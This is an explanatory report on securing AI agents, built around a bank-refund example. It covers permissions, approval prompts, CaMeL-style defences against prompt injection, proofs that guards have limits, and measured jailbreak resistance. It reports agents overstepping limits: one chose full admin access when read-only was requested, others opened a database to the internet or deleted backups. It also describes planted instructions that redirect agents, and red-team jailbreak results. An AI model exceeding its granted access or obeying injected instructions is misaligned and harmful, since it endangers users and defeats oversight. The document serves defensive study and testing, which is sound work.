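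An agent may request more access than it needs even when no attacker is involved. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal case in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. A classifier that reviews the agent's tool calls blocked the action.

The permissions a job requires also depend on how the agent does it. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, an agent can prepare a report from approved records on the user's own machine, or it can retrieve a larger dataset and send it to an outside analysis service. Using the outside service may require every permission in the second plan, but preparing the report does not. If A is the set of permissions a plan requires and G is the set the user has granted, the agent should first look for a plan with A ⊆ G, and ask for more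 permissions only if it finds none.

Permission to use a tool is usually too broad unless it also limits the tool's parameters. The bank's policy may permit refunds of up to £50 to the customer's own account, while the credential that the application passes to the payment system says only "may issue refunds". The payment system then finds a genuine credential and pays £900. Zhou and Zhang express the requirement as a relation between two sets:

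effects that the credentials and checks allow ⊆ effects that the policy permits

A £900 refund is in the set on the left but not in the one on the right, so part of the bank's policy did not reach the payment system, even though every component worked as designed.

Limits on totals are harder to enforce than limits on single calls. Suppose a customer may receive £50 in refunds a month, and two agents handle her complaints. If both check her allowance before either pays, each finds £50 left and she receives £100. To prevent this, the application has to check the allowance and reserve the refund amount in one indivisible step.

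Failed connections cause a related problem. If the payment system doesn't respond to a £30 refund request, the application cannot tell whether the customer has the money. It can safely repeat the request under the same identifier if the payment system recognises duplicates. But Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may respond to a timeout by changing its plan. If the model then proposes two refunds of £15, these carry new identifiers, so the payment system won't recognise them as duplicates and the customer may receive £60. The bank should count the first £30 as spent until the payment system confirms that the refund was not paid.

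Even careful limits leave room for harm, because an agent that can do useful work can usually also do damage. In an example from He and Yu, an agent assigned to fix repeated database connection timeouts opens the database to the entire internet. Another agent, told to free disk space, deletes the only usable backups because it misreads a folder name. Both commands are valid, and both agents have permission to run them. An administrator could forbid public access to databases, but would have to think of that case in advance. A broader ban on changing firewall settings would block changes that an agent needs to make to repair networks.

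He and Yu's panel of models judges whether each change makes sense in its context. In their tests, it approved 0.3% of unsafe changes, compared with 18.5% for a single model, and typically took 1.5 to 4 seconds. The figures leave out ambiguous scenarios, where the panel's members would be most likely to disagree. The panel can also make the same errors as content checks, because its members decide by interpreting text. It is best used in addition to fixed limits, which still hold when the panel is wrong.

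### Approval steps

An approval step helps only if the reviewer considers the request, and there is good evidence that many don't. According to Anthropic, users of its programming agent Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. The company therefore paid for a study in which 1,053 testers each received one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary prompts. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, which reviews tool calls in place of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands.

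The testers worked in an artificial environment and had no code of their own to lose, so real users may be more careful. Anthropic also published the study to justify making auto mode the default. But reports from real use suggest the same problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems with agents and files. In 80 cases users had let the agent proceed without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't give them enough information to decide.

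*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the content of an approval prompt matters. Its 80 volunteers each received 12 requests, half of them unsafe, on one of four versions of the approval screen.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
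| The exact tool arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's original instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. Rearranging the facts may also have helped, but with only 20 people per screen, the difference between the last two rows could be chance. Reviewers with the best screen still approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, although unsafe requests were far more common than they would be at a bank.

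The bank can improve its approval step by using it rarely. If it pays 1,000 refunds a day and 3% of them exceed £50, employees review 30. With a limit of £10 they might have to review 600, and would soon approve them by habit. The approval screen should show the exact amount and the receiving account next to the fee in the bank's records. Hossain and colleagues also advise checking again if the arguments change after the review, so that an approval for £80 cannot release £800.

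Another option is to ask for approval of a whole plan instead of each step, which *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists as a way to reduce fatigue. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests. Some surely reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, not because it is dangerous, but users do seem to read the plans.

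### Tracking where data came from

None of these limits prevents a hidden instruction from causing a £50 refund. To prevent that, the bank needs to know whether untrusted text influenced the refund. Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data, passes the label on to anything computed from it, and checks the labels before each tool call. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the simplest scheme, in which data is labelled "trusted" or "untrusted" and anything derived from both is untrusted.

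Labels can also record who may read something. *Flowsh* (2026), which applies the method to a command-line program for agents, gives the rule for combining them. If users A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another, a summary of both may go only to

{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}.

Language models make this difficult because any part of the prompt can influence any word of the output. Once the bank's assistant has read an uploaded statement, everything it writes afterwards has to count as untrusted, and a strict rule would block every refund.

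CaMeL, which a team led by Google DeepMind published in 2025, avoids this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that makes the plan. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains that it extends a design he proposed in 2023, with one model that plans and another that reads. The planning model receives only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. For a duplicated fee, the program might be:

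```
statement = read_upload()
amount = ask_reading_model("Find the duplicated fee", statement)
issue_refund(account=customer, amount=amount)
```

The reading model, which has no tools, extracts the amount from the statement. An interpreter, the software that runs the program line by line, stores the amount without showing it to the planning model. A hidden instruction in the statement can therefore change the amount, but it cannot add a fourth line to the program to send money elsewhere.

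Willison's original design would still have paid a false amount. CaMeL deals with this by labelling every value with its sources and permitted readers, as *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes. Before each tool call, the interpreter passes the arguments and their labels to a policy, a small function that allows or denies the call. The bank could write a policy that accepts an amount from an uploaded statement only if the bank's own records show the same fee twice.

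CaMeL applies its policies while the program runs, so it may detect only at the last step that the program lacks a required approval. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole program before any tool runs, and send the planning model a description of any fault to repair.

### CaMeL's security and its cost

Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks in areas such as banking, travel and office work, together with attacks that plant instructions in the data. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, includes a rerun of CaMeL on the full benchmark. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw completed 59 but did not stop every attack.

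Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, tested CaMeL with its policies on and off. They ran the 16 banking tasks three times each with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. CaMeL completed 32 of 48 runs with the policies off and 18 with them on. Across GPT-5.2 and a second model, five attacks succeeded in the 622 attacked runs that finished with the policies off, and none succeeded with them on. So the separation of planning from reading stopped nearly all the attacks, and the policies stopped the remaining few but reduced the number of completed banking runs by almost half.

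The policies are still worthwhile. Separation alone defeated about two thirds of the benchmark's attacks, because they needed a tool that the planned program would never have called. A real attacker would concentrate on the remaining third, where the plan already contains a suitable payment and only the amount or the recipient has to change.

Garby and colleagues also built a successor called Randori. Before the system reads any outside data, its planning model can allow a tool to use a particular untrusted value. This exception recovers many of the lost tasks. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 36 of 48 runs. Across three models, only two attacks succeeded in 1,296 runs. Garby and colleagues found faults in how CaMeL's interpreter tracks labels, and used computer-checked proofs to rule out such faults in their own interpreter. The proofs apply Anderson's requirement that people be able to verify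 a monitor to a component much larger than the £50 rule.

The protection can fail when several agents work together, even if each uses CaMeL. One agent may treat a text as untrusted data and then include it in a message to another, which accepts the whole message as instructions. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) adapted AgentDojo to such teams and tested five models with the policies off. On average, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL and 0.2% when each agent used it separately. None succeeded when the agents also sent instructions and untrusted data through separate channels.

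These restrictions reduce task success less for more capable models. On a second benchmark, which covers industrial maintenance work, CaMeL lowered task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The separate channels lowered those two models' success by less than one further point.

Token overhead depends heavily on the design. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) compares versions of CaMeL and FIDES, another system that tracks labels, for agents that operate a computer through its screen. The overhead was 1.88 times for CaMeL and 29.6 times for FIDES, which calls its planning model again at every step. Somebody also has to write and update the policies, which Willison doubts ordinary users can do.

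### Permitted actions that serve a bad end

An action can violate a user's instructions even when every part of it is permitted. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all permitted, but sending the report would violate the user's instructions because of what the agent copied into it several steps earlier.

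Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records which files the agent derived from which, and compares each consequential action with the user's original restriction. In tests with two small open models, it reduced the number of runs with an unauthorised effect from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one model, and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each model also completed four fewer of its 120 ordinary runs with the monitor. Without the record of derived files, the monitor detected 60% of multi-step violations instead of 86%. It detected 64% when part of the event log was missing, so this kind of control depends on observing every action even more than a simple limit does.

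A complete record is still not enough to prevent an attack when the user asks the agent to do whatever a document says. In both successful attacks on Randori, the user had told the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. According to Garby and colleagues, the only way to stop such attacks with labels is to forbid all payments based on untrusted files, including legitimate ones.

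The same could happen at the bank if a customer uploads a letter, apparently from her branch, that promises her a refund. The label shows that the amount came from the letter, but not whether the branch wrote it. If the letter promises £400, the £50 rule sends the case to an employee, who can call the branch. If it promises £40 and the bank accepts such letters, the assistant pays, and the account's monthly limit determines how often a forger can do this.

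## Which rules can be enforced exactly

The bank's £50 rule correctly classifies every refund it examines, while its fraud classifier makes mistakes. For some rules, more training data or a larger model cannot eliminate such mistakes. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves that if a model can produce any text, a check can enforce a rule without error only when an algorithm can determine, for every text, whether it breaks the rule. The proof is short and relies on results from the 1930s about the limits of computation.

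### Generators, policies and guards

Amer and colleagues model the AI system as a generator, a program that takes a prompt and a random seed and returns a finite string of characters. The seed represents the random choices that let a model answer the same prompt in different ways. A generator is full if every finite string is its output for some prompt and seed.

A policy is a set of forbidden strings. For example, the rule "never print a card number" is the set of all strings that contain a card number. Every string is either in the set or not, so any error comes from the guard, not from a vague rule.

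A guard is a program that receives a prompt and an output, always finishes, and either blocks the output or passes it. It is sound if it blocks every forbidden output, and permissive if it passes every permitted one. A guard can easily be sound by blocking everything or permissive by passing everything. An exact guard is both sound and permissive, so it has no false negatives and no false positives.

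### Decidable and undecidable policies

A policy is decidable if some algorithm can determine, for every string, whether the policy forbids it. The algorithm may take a very long time, but it must always finish.

The best-known undecidable problem is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever finish. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no algorithm solves it. If a program H could take the text of any program and correctly report whether that program finishes when it runs on its own text, a programmer could use H to write another program, D. D would run H on whatever text it receives, then run forever if H reports "finishes" and stop if H reports "runs forever". When D runs on its own text, whatever H reports about D is wrong, so H cannot exist.

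Running a program can show that it finishes but cannot show that it runs forever, because a program still running after a year may finish the next day.

### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 1 has two parts, both for a full generator:

- (a) An exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable.
- (b) For an undecidable policy, any guard makes infinitely many errors. A sound guard therefore blocks an infinite number of permitted outputs, while a permissive one lets through an infinite number of forbidden outputs.

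Half of part (a) is immediate. If an algorithm decides the policy, the bank can use that algorithm as its guard.

For the other half, suppose an exact guard exists. The following algorithm then decides whether any given string w is forbidden. It first tries every combination of prompt and seed in a fixed order until the generator returns w. This search always ends, because a full generator can produce every string. The algorithm then gives the guard both w and the prompt it found, since the guard examines prompts as well as outputs. The guard is exact, so it blocks w if and only if w is forbidden. A policy with an exact guard is therefore decidable.

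For part (b), suppose a guard for an undecidable policy gave the wrong verdict on only 40 strings. Adding a table of those strings and their correct verdicts would turn the guard into an algorithm that decides the policy, which is impossible. The same argument works for any finite number of errors, so the guard must make infinitely many. Nobody has to know which strings belong in the table, because the existence of such an algorithm is already a contradiction. A sound guard never passes a forbidden output, so all its errors are permitted outputs that it blocks. Likewise, all a permissive guard's errors are forbidden outputs that it passes.

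The proof applies to any guard program that always finishes, including one that is itself a language model. Amer and colleagues show that adding randomness doesn't help, because for an undecidable policy, every randomised guard is wrong with probability at least one half on some output.

They also prove that if a policy forbids infinitely many strings, no algorithm can determine from a guard's code whether the guard is sound. An engineer may still be able to prove that a particular guard is sound, but no tool can correctly certify or reject every guard a supplier might submit.

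### Four rules

Software can always determine whether an answer contains a phrase from a banned list by reading the answer once from left to right and tracking how much of each phrase it has matched so far. Such a rule can also use a little context, for instance by forbidding a word unless a particular second word follows it.

A rule that requires a valid format is usually decidable too. Checking that every opening bracket has a matching closing one takes more memory than checking for listed phrases, because the software has to count the open brackets, but it always finishes with the right answer. The parser that checks the bank's refund records is therefore an exact guard for the rule "every record must have the required fields". It passes a well-formed request for £900 because that rule doesn't limit the amount.

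The rule "Never state a falsehood" is undecidable even for statements about whole numbers that use addition, multiplication, comparison, and phrases such as "for every number". Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931 implies that no algorithm can list all the true statements of this kind without including false ones. A guard that passed every true statement and blocked every false one would make such a list possible, because a program could go through all the statements and print those that the guard passes.

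A narrower rule about truth can be decidable. An algorithm can decide whether any arithmetic statement that uses addition but not multiplication is true. The bank could also require the assistant to state each fee in a fixed form that gives its name and amount, and then compare each one with its price list. That check would be exact for the rule "never state a fee that differs from the price list".

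The rule "Never output code that deletes files when run" is also undecidable. A program can first carry out the calculations of another program X without touching any files, and then delete everything in a folder. It deletes the files if and only if X finishes, so a guard that judged all such programs correctly would solve the halting problem. Amer and colleagues extend this result to every policy that judges programs only by their actions, provided it forbids some programs and permits others. Their result is a version of Henry Rice's 1953 theorem.

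A guard could confirm that a program is harmful by running it in isolation until it deletes something. But no procedure can confirm the safety of every safe program, and *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about gatekeepers for AI agents. The bank can avoid this problem by accepting only programs whose maximum number of steps it can calculate in advance. The guard can then run each one to the end and see what it does.

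Amer and colleagues also consider rules about what an answer leads its reader to do. They prove that such a rule is undecidable if the reader carries out any program exactly, with unlimited time and memory. People don't do that, and they state that their result is not a theorem about persuasion.

### Monitoring actions

A monitor examines a program's actions while it runs and can stop the program before its next action. The monitor's policy is a set of forbidden sequences of actions, and every continuation of a forbidden sequence is also forbidden. According to Theorem 2, an exact monitor exists for a policy if and only if an algorithm can decide, for every finite sequence, whether the policy forbids it.

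This condition is much easier to meet. If the bank lists the harmful actions, such as deleting a file, the monitor can check each proposed action against the list and stop the program when one matches. With the program that runs X and then deletes a folder, the monitor doesn't need to predict whether X will finish. If X finishes, the monitor stops the deletion that comes next, and if X runs forever, the program never reaches the deletion. The monitor prevents every deletion without interrupting any harmless program, which no guard can do by examining the program's text.

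The £50 rule works the same way if the monitor receives the amount of each refund. A monthly limit is also decidable, since the monitor only has to add up earlier refunds.

The guarantee holds only if the bank has named every harmful action and the monitor observes every action and can stop each one. In practice, monitors often don't observe every action. In Toyoda and colleagues' tests, for example, some actions bypassed the controls.

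Monitoring also doesn't help when the harm is in a message's content. If the assistant must not email false statements to customers, the monitor can stop an email, but it first has to decide whether the statement in it is false. Amer and colleagues prove that if a policy on texts is undecidable, no monitor can exactly enforce a ban on delivering texts that violate it. When the assistant delivers code to another program, the bank can monitor that program's actions instead, but it can't do this when the recipient is a customer.

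### What monitors cannot enforce

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) showed that a monitor that can act only by stopping the program can enforce only safety properties, which require that some bad thing never happens. A violation of a safety property occurs at a definite point in a single run, and nothing the program does later can undo it. For example, a monitor can prevent a program from sending messages after it has read a file, and it only has to record whether the program has read one yet.

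Some important rules are not safety properties. In one of Schneider's examples, a customer pays for a service. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except deliver the service, but it cannot make the seller deliver it. The bank's monitor can likewise block wrongful refunds but cannot ensure that a customer who is owed £30 receives it. Monitors that can also insert actions can enforce more rules. A rule that nobody may wait more than ten seconds for a resource is a safety property, but a monitor cannot enforce it by stopping the program, because time keeps passing after the program stops.

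Rules about information flow are even harder to enforce. Whether an answer reveals a secret depends partly on what the program would have written if the secret had been different, and a single run doesn't show that. Schneider points out that monitors can prevent leaks only by enforcing a stricter rule. For example, when a CaMeL policy uses labels to block payments based on untrusted text, it also blocks those with correct amounts. Part of CaMeL's loss of completed tasks would therefore remain even in a perfect implementation.

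*Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) compares monitors with two other methods, checking a program before it runs and rewriting it. It shows that an advance check can exactly enforce a rule if and only if the rule is decidable, which is the counterpart of Theorem 1 for programs. For an undecidable rule, the check has to enforce a stricter one. For example, to ensure that every program eventually finishes, it could accept only programs that finish within 100 steps, but it would then reject many that finish later.

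Monitors can enforce some rules that advance checks cannot, but they may detect a violation too late. Hamlen and colleagues describe a service that grants a program access to a resource and cannot revoke it. When the program signals that it will not use the resource again, the service grants access to a second program. If the first program then uses the resource anyway, the monitor detects the violation, but both programs already have access.

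Rewriting can enforce some rules that no monitor can. In another of their examples, a directory contains a secret file, and programs must behave exactly as they would if the file did not exist. A monitor would have to compare the program's behaviour with a run that never happened. A rewriter can change the program so that any directory listing it receives omits the file, without having to determine whether the original program would have reacted to it. The bank can do something similar by removing other customers' transactions from query results before the model receives them. The model then cannot reveal those transactions, whatever customer requests or hidden instructions it receives.

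Hamlen and colleagues also point out that a control may fail either because it lacks information or because it lacks the computational power to use the information it has. The personal-data detector that cannot identify whose address it has found lacks only information, which the bank's records can supply. By contrast, no additional information would let a guard determine, for every program, whether the program eventually deletes a file.

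### Earlier results on filtering language models

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) applied Rice's theorem to the outputs of language models in *LLM Censorship*, three years before Amer and colleagues. They acknowledged that the theorem doesn't strictly apply, because real computers have limited memory and real answers have limited length, so they added a second result that covers answers of limited length.

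This result has three main assumptions. The model can encode its answer in any reversible code the user describes. The user may know how to decode it, and the provider doesn't know which codes the user knows. Finally, if the policy forbids a text, it also forbids every encoded version the recipient can decode. Under these assumptions, any answer might be an encoded version of a forbidden one, so the policy must either permit everything or forbid everything.

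Amer and colleagues nevertheless find that an exact guard exists whenever outputs have limited length. Their result is compatible with Glukhov and colleagues' because they treat a policy as a fixed set of strings, whereas Glukhov and colleagues treat it as dependent on what the recipient can decode.

Under the assumption about encoded versions, a bank would have to forbid "Your overdraft fee was £30" because two people could have agreed that this sentence stands for something else. No bank would adopt such a policy. Glukhov and colleagues concede that real models may not follow complicated encoding instructions reliably. Their result matters more for a general assistant, which has to produce code and unusual text, than for the bank's assistant, which can withhold anything that isn't ordinary prose about accounts. The strictest remedy they discuss is to let the model return only answers from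 an approved list, which prevents unexpected outputs but makes the model much less useful. They also describe a harm that Amer and colleagues' model leaves out, which comes from combining several permitted answers.

An exact guard may also exist but be too slow to use. The main result of *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) relies on the cryptographic assumption that time-lock puzzles exist. These puzzles are quick to create but take a set amount of computing time to solve. Under this assumption, some language models have harmful prompts that are easy to produce but that no filter running much faster than the model can distinguish from innocent ones.

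A second result is that for every language model there is another, about equally fast, whose outputs are harmful by some measure that the filter cannot compute. No efficient filter, even one that runs longer than the model, can distinguish these outputs from those of the first model. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complex business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients, whose harm is difficult to recognise from the text.

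Both results prove that such models exist, but they don't show that any model on the market is one. Ball and colleagues admit that the models in their proofs behave in contrived ways, but reply that contrived weaknesses have become real before. They cite a 2016 theft of more than $60 million, which exploited a flaw experts had considered theoretical in programs on the Ethereum blockchain.

The assumption about speed is realistic, because a deployer usually wants a guard model that uses much less compute than the main model. The result on prompts also assumes that the filter lacks full access to the model's internals, so it doesn't directly cover the probes that Anthropic and Google DeepMind use, which read the model's activations. This gives developers a reason to run such checks themselves, but it doesn't prove that probes catch what outside filters miss.

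*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts Gödel's theorem to prompts and concludes that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt gets past them (explained in Help Net Security, *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*, 2026). The existence of such a prompt does not determine how long an attacker would need to find it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, where Vassilev works, presents the proof as a reason to monitor AI systems continuously and update their defences.

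### Applying the theorem to real systems

Theorem 1 assumes a full generator, but every deployed model has a limit on the length of its answers. It can therefore produce only finitely many strings, and a table listing the correct verdict for each would be an exact guard. Such a table would be too large to use, because with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 100,000^500 = 10^2,500 possible answers of 500 tokens. Also, if the policy is undecidable, no algorithm can produce an exact guard for every length limit it is given. A particular system might still have an exact guard that takes little compute, and Amer and colleagues do not rule this out.

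Even very short outputs can be hard to judge. A program of about ten lines can search for positive whole numbers that satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ with n greater than 2, and delete a folder if it finds any. Pierre de Fermat claimed in about 1637 that no such numbers exist, and Andrew Wiles completed a proof in 1994. The program is therefore harmless, and a simple guard that allowed it in 1990 would have been right, but nobody could have known that with certainty at the time.

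However, a guard that blocked the Fermat program would not harm the bank, because no customer needs that program. A guard could even make infinitely many errors in theory and none in practice, if it erred only on answers longer than a million characters.

Amer and colleagues show that the theorem sets no minimum on a guard's average error, even for an undecidable policy. If outputs occur with fixed probabilities, then for any tolerance δ above zero, some finite set of outputs has a total probability greater than 1 − δ. A guard that passes the permitted outputs in this set and blocks everything else never passes a forbidden output, and the probability that it blocks a permitted one is less than δ. With δ = 0.001, it wrongly blocks fewer than one output in 1,000. The argument doesn't provide a way to build this guard, because somebody would first have to classify every output in the set correctly,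 so the error rate of a real guard can be established only by measurement.

An average over ordinary use also says little about attackers, who choose their requests in order to find the errors. Let α be the share of uses that come from attackers, σ the probability that an attacker gets a forbidden output past the guard, and λ the smallest loss from such an output. The expected loss per use is then at least

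α × σ × λ.

Suppose one use in 10,000 comes from an attacker, 5% of attacks succeed, and each success costs the bank £900. The expected loss is 0.0001 × 0.05 × £900 = £0.0045 per use, or £4,500 per million uses. If attackers find a method that works half the time, the loss rises to £45,000 per million uses, while the error rate on ordinary customers' messages stays the same. This calculation also applies to decidable policies, since it doesn't depend on the theorem.

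### Writing rules as tolerated error rates

Amer and colleagues conclude that nobody should demand that a system "never output X" when X is defined by its meaning or effect and the only control inspects the output. They recommend instead specifying a tolerated error rate and the kind of use and adversary it applies to, and naming who reviews the cases the guard gets wrong.

For example, the bank might start with the rule "the assistant never recommends a particular investment" and turn it into these requirements:

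- In ordinary customer conversations, at most one answer in 10,000 recommends a particular investment, and the guard blocks at most one permitted answer in 200.
- Ten paid testers, with 20 hours each and the same access as customers, obtain a recommendation in at most 2% of their attempts.
- The complaints team reviews disputed cases and can suspend the service.

The bank can test these requirements, but testing takes work. To be 95% confident of meeting the first limit, reviewers would have to read about 30,000 randomly chosen answers and find no recommendations. The second requirement covers only testers with that much time and access, and a more skilled attacker might succeed more often.

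The theorem doesn't prove that the original rule was unenforceable, because it applies only to precisely defined sets of strings, and nobody has defined "recommends" precisely enough to determine one. The advice is still good, because a rule with unclear boundaries will produce errors whether or not a precise version would be decidable. The theorem shows that for some rules, even a precise definition would not remove the errors.

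The bank should keep an absolute rule where it can enforce it exactly. It can require approval for every refund above £50, provided that every refund passes through the check. Some rules are best split in two. For example, the bank can run the assistant's code only where a monitor stops every deletion, and set a tolerated error rate for code that customers copy and run on their own computers.

A tolerated rate of one harmed customer in 10,000 is a requirement for the guard. It doesn't give the bank permission to harm that customer, and it doesn't have to limit what the bank owes the people it harms. The bank can promise to compensate every customer whose details it leaks, even though it cannot guarantee that its guard will prevent every leak.

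The limit on wrong blocks matters for safety as well as convenience. Amer and colleagues argue that a guard can cause harm by withholding a needed warning or remedy. If the bank's guard against fraud instructions blocked every description of a scam, the assistant could no longer warn a customer who was about to send her savings to a fraudster.

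## How well content checks perform when measured

A bank that sets tolerated error rates for a content check needs to compare them with two measurements, the share of forbidden items the check stops and the share of permitted items it blocks by mistake. A stricter threshold tends to raise both, so the first figure means little without the second at the same setting.

The most detailed public measurements come from Anthropic, which paid red-teamers (testers who play the part of attackers) to attack its own classifiers. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should prevent. Anthropic was mainly looking for universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly all forbidden questions in a subject, because someone without training would need correct answers to many questions in a row to make a chemical weapon.

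### Anthropic's classifiers in 2025

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. The testers received ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and could earn up to $15,000 for a method that got them answered. The team estimates from usage logs that the testers spent 4,720 hours on the attacks, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. A language model graded each answer against a list of points that an unrestricted model usually gives, and an answer counted if it earned at least half the unrestricted model's score.

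None of the 113 reports that testers submitted answered all ten questions, and nine answered more than six. When the team required as much detail as an unrestricted model gives, no report answered more than five, and the best tester reached six by combining several reports. The result depended heavily on the questions, since only four reports got an answer to the hardest one and more than 30 got an answer to the easiest. Some testers also earned points by exploiting the grading, for instance with very long answers, so the scores probably overstate how much useful information testers obtained.

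The prototype refused 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable as a product. A later version, trained to block information about chemical weapons, was much closer to usable. Sharma and colleagues tested it on 5,681 prepared attack prompts that used techniques absent from its training data. The model blocked 95% of them with the classifiers and 14% without. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. They added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

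### The 2026 successor

Cunningham and colleagues had testers attack four designs, from the pair of separate classifiers to the system that combines a probe with a second-stage classifier. They counted a finding as serious if one attack method obtained answers to more than five of eight questions and each answer had at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Attempts | Serious finds | Refusals in live traffic | Compute for the checks |
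|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100% |
| One exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final design. They found one serious vulnerability, which took 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak. Testers had found four universal jailbreaks against the oldest design, after 27 hours on average, and one against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours.

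The saving in compute is large and fairly certain, but the gain in strength is less certain because testers made so few serious finds. At the oldest design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 serious finds. If the final design were no stronger than the oldest, testers would still have made at most one about 12% of the time. Anthropic also changed the questions and the payments between rounds, and the four designs did not all protect the same model.

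In Cunningham and colleagues' table, the final system has a refusal rate of 0.05%, compared with 0.073% for the older design, and the two intermediate designs refused less than the final one. The improvement looks larger, about sevenfold, when they compare the final system with the 2025 figure of 0.38%.

An average over all traffic also hides which users are refused most often. Most people ask about recipes, emails and homework, which are unlikely to trigger a weapons classifier. Sharma and colleagues found that wrong refusals rose more for questions about chemistry, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. Suppose chemists send 1% of all requests and receive half of the refusals. An overall refusal rate of 0.05% then means that the service refuses 2.5% of the chemists' requests. The bank should measure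 wrong blocks separately for customers who report threats or fraud, since a filter for violence or scams will mostly affect them.

### How long safeguards hold against experts

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests the safeguards of leading AI companies by attacking them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, states that the institute's experts have found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested. The answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

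Attackers now need much more time to get past the safeguards, at least in some areas. The institute compares attempts to get help with biological misuse from two systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the first, because a publicly known method still worked. The second took more than seven hours and a new method, roughly 40 times as much effort. Both systems were among the most advanced in the field, and biology is one of the best-defended subjects, so the comparison shows what a determined developer can achieve and doesn't represent a typical service.

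Safeguards on other subjects are much easier to break. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk about the institute's work, puts the time needed for an attack at five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Safeguards also vary between companies, and some recent systems in the institute's tests could be broken with basic methods that anyone could find. In data from a public attack competition, more capable models were hardly any safer, with capability accounting for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). The institute concludes that the strength of a system's safeguards depends mostly on how much effort its developer puts into them.

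This unevenness matters to a bank because the rules it cares about are rarely the ones developers defend best. A developer that has worked for years to block help with biological weapons has probably done very little to stop an assistant from recommending particular shares. The institute also suggests that a subject with few harmless uses may be easier to defend without blocking legitimate requests. That advantage probably doesn't extend to shares, since many questions about them are harmless.

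### Comparing products

Comparisons of guard models often involve a company with a product of its own. Artificial Analysis ran its comparison in partnership with NVIDIA, which supplies guardrail software. *Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (Geada, Misiura and Cyril, 2026), published on Red Hat's developer site, compares Red Hat's guardrails with a rival approach. More independent testers have concentrated on complete models with whatever safeguards their developers provide. Their results help a buyer choose a model but do not show what a separate guard would add.

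*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the non-profit research group FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each of four leading models for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimates differ by more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI estimated a cost of at least $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, because none of the attacks it tried on them worked, and less than $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

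Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* instead measures the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The company keeps its test prompts private so that developers cannot train on them. In its November 2026 results for chemical weapons, the chance was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon.

Rankings can change when testers continue the conversation after a refusal. Cisco, which sells security products, tested 15 models first with single messages and then with attacks over several turns.

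| Model | Single message | Several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Lowest of the 15 models | 2.19% | 7.89% |
| Highest of the 15 models | 64.91% | 88.30% |

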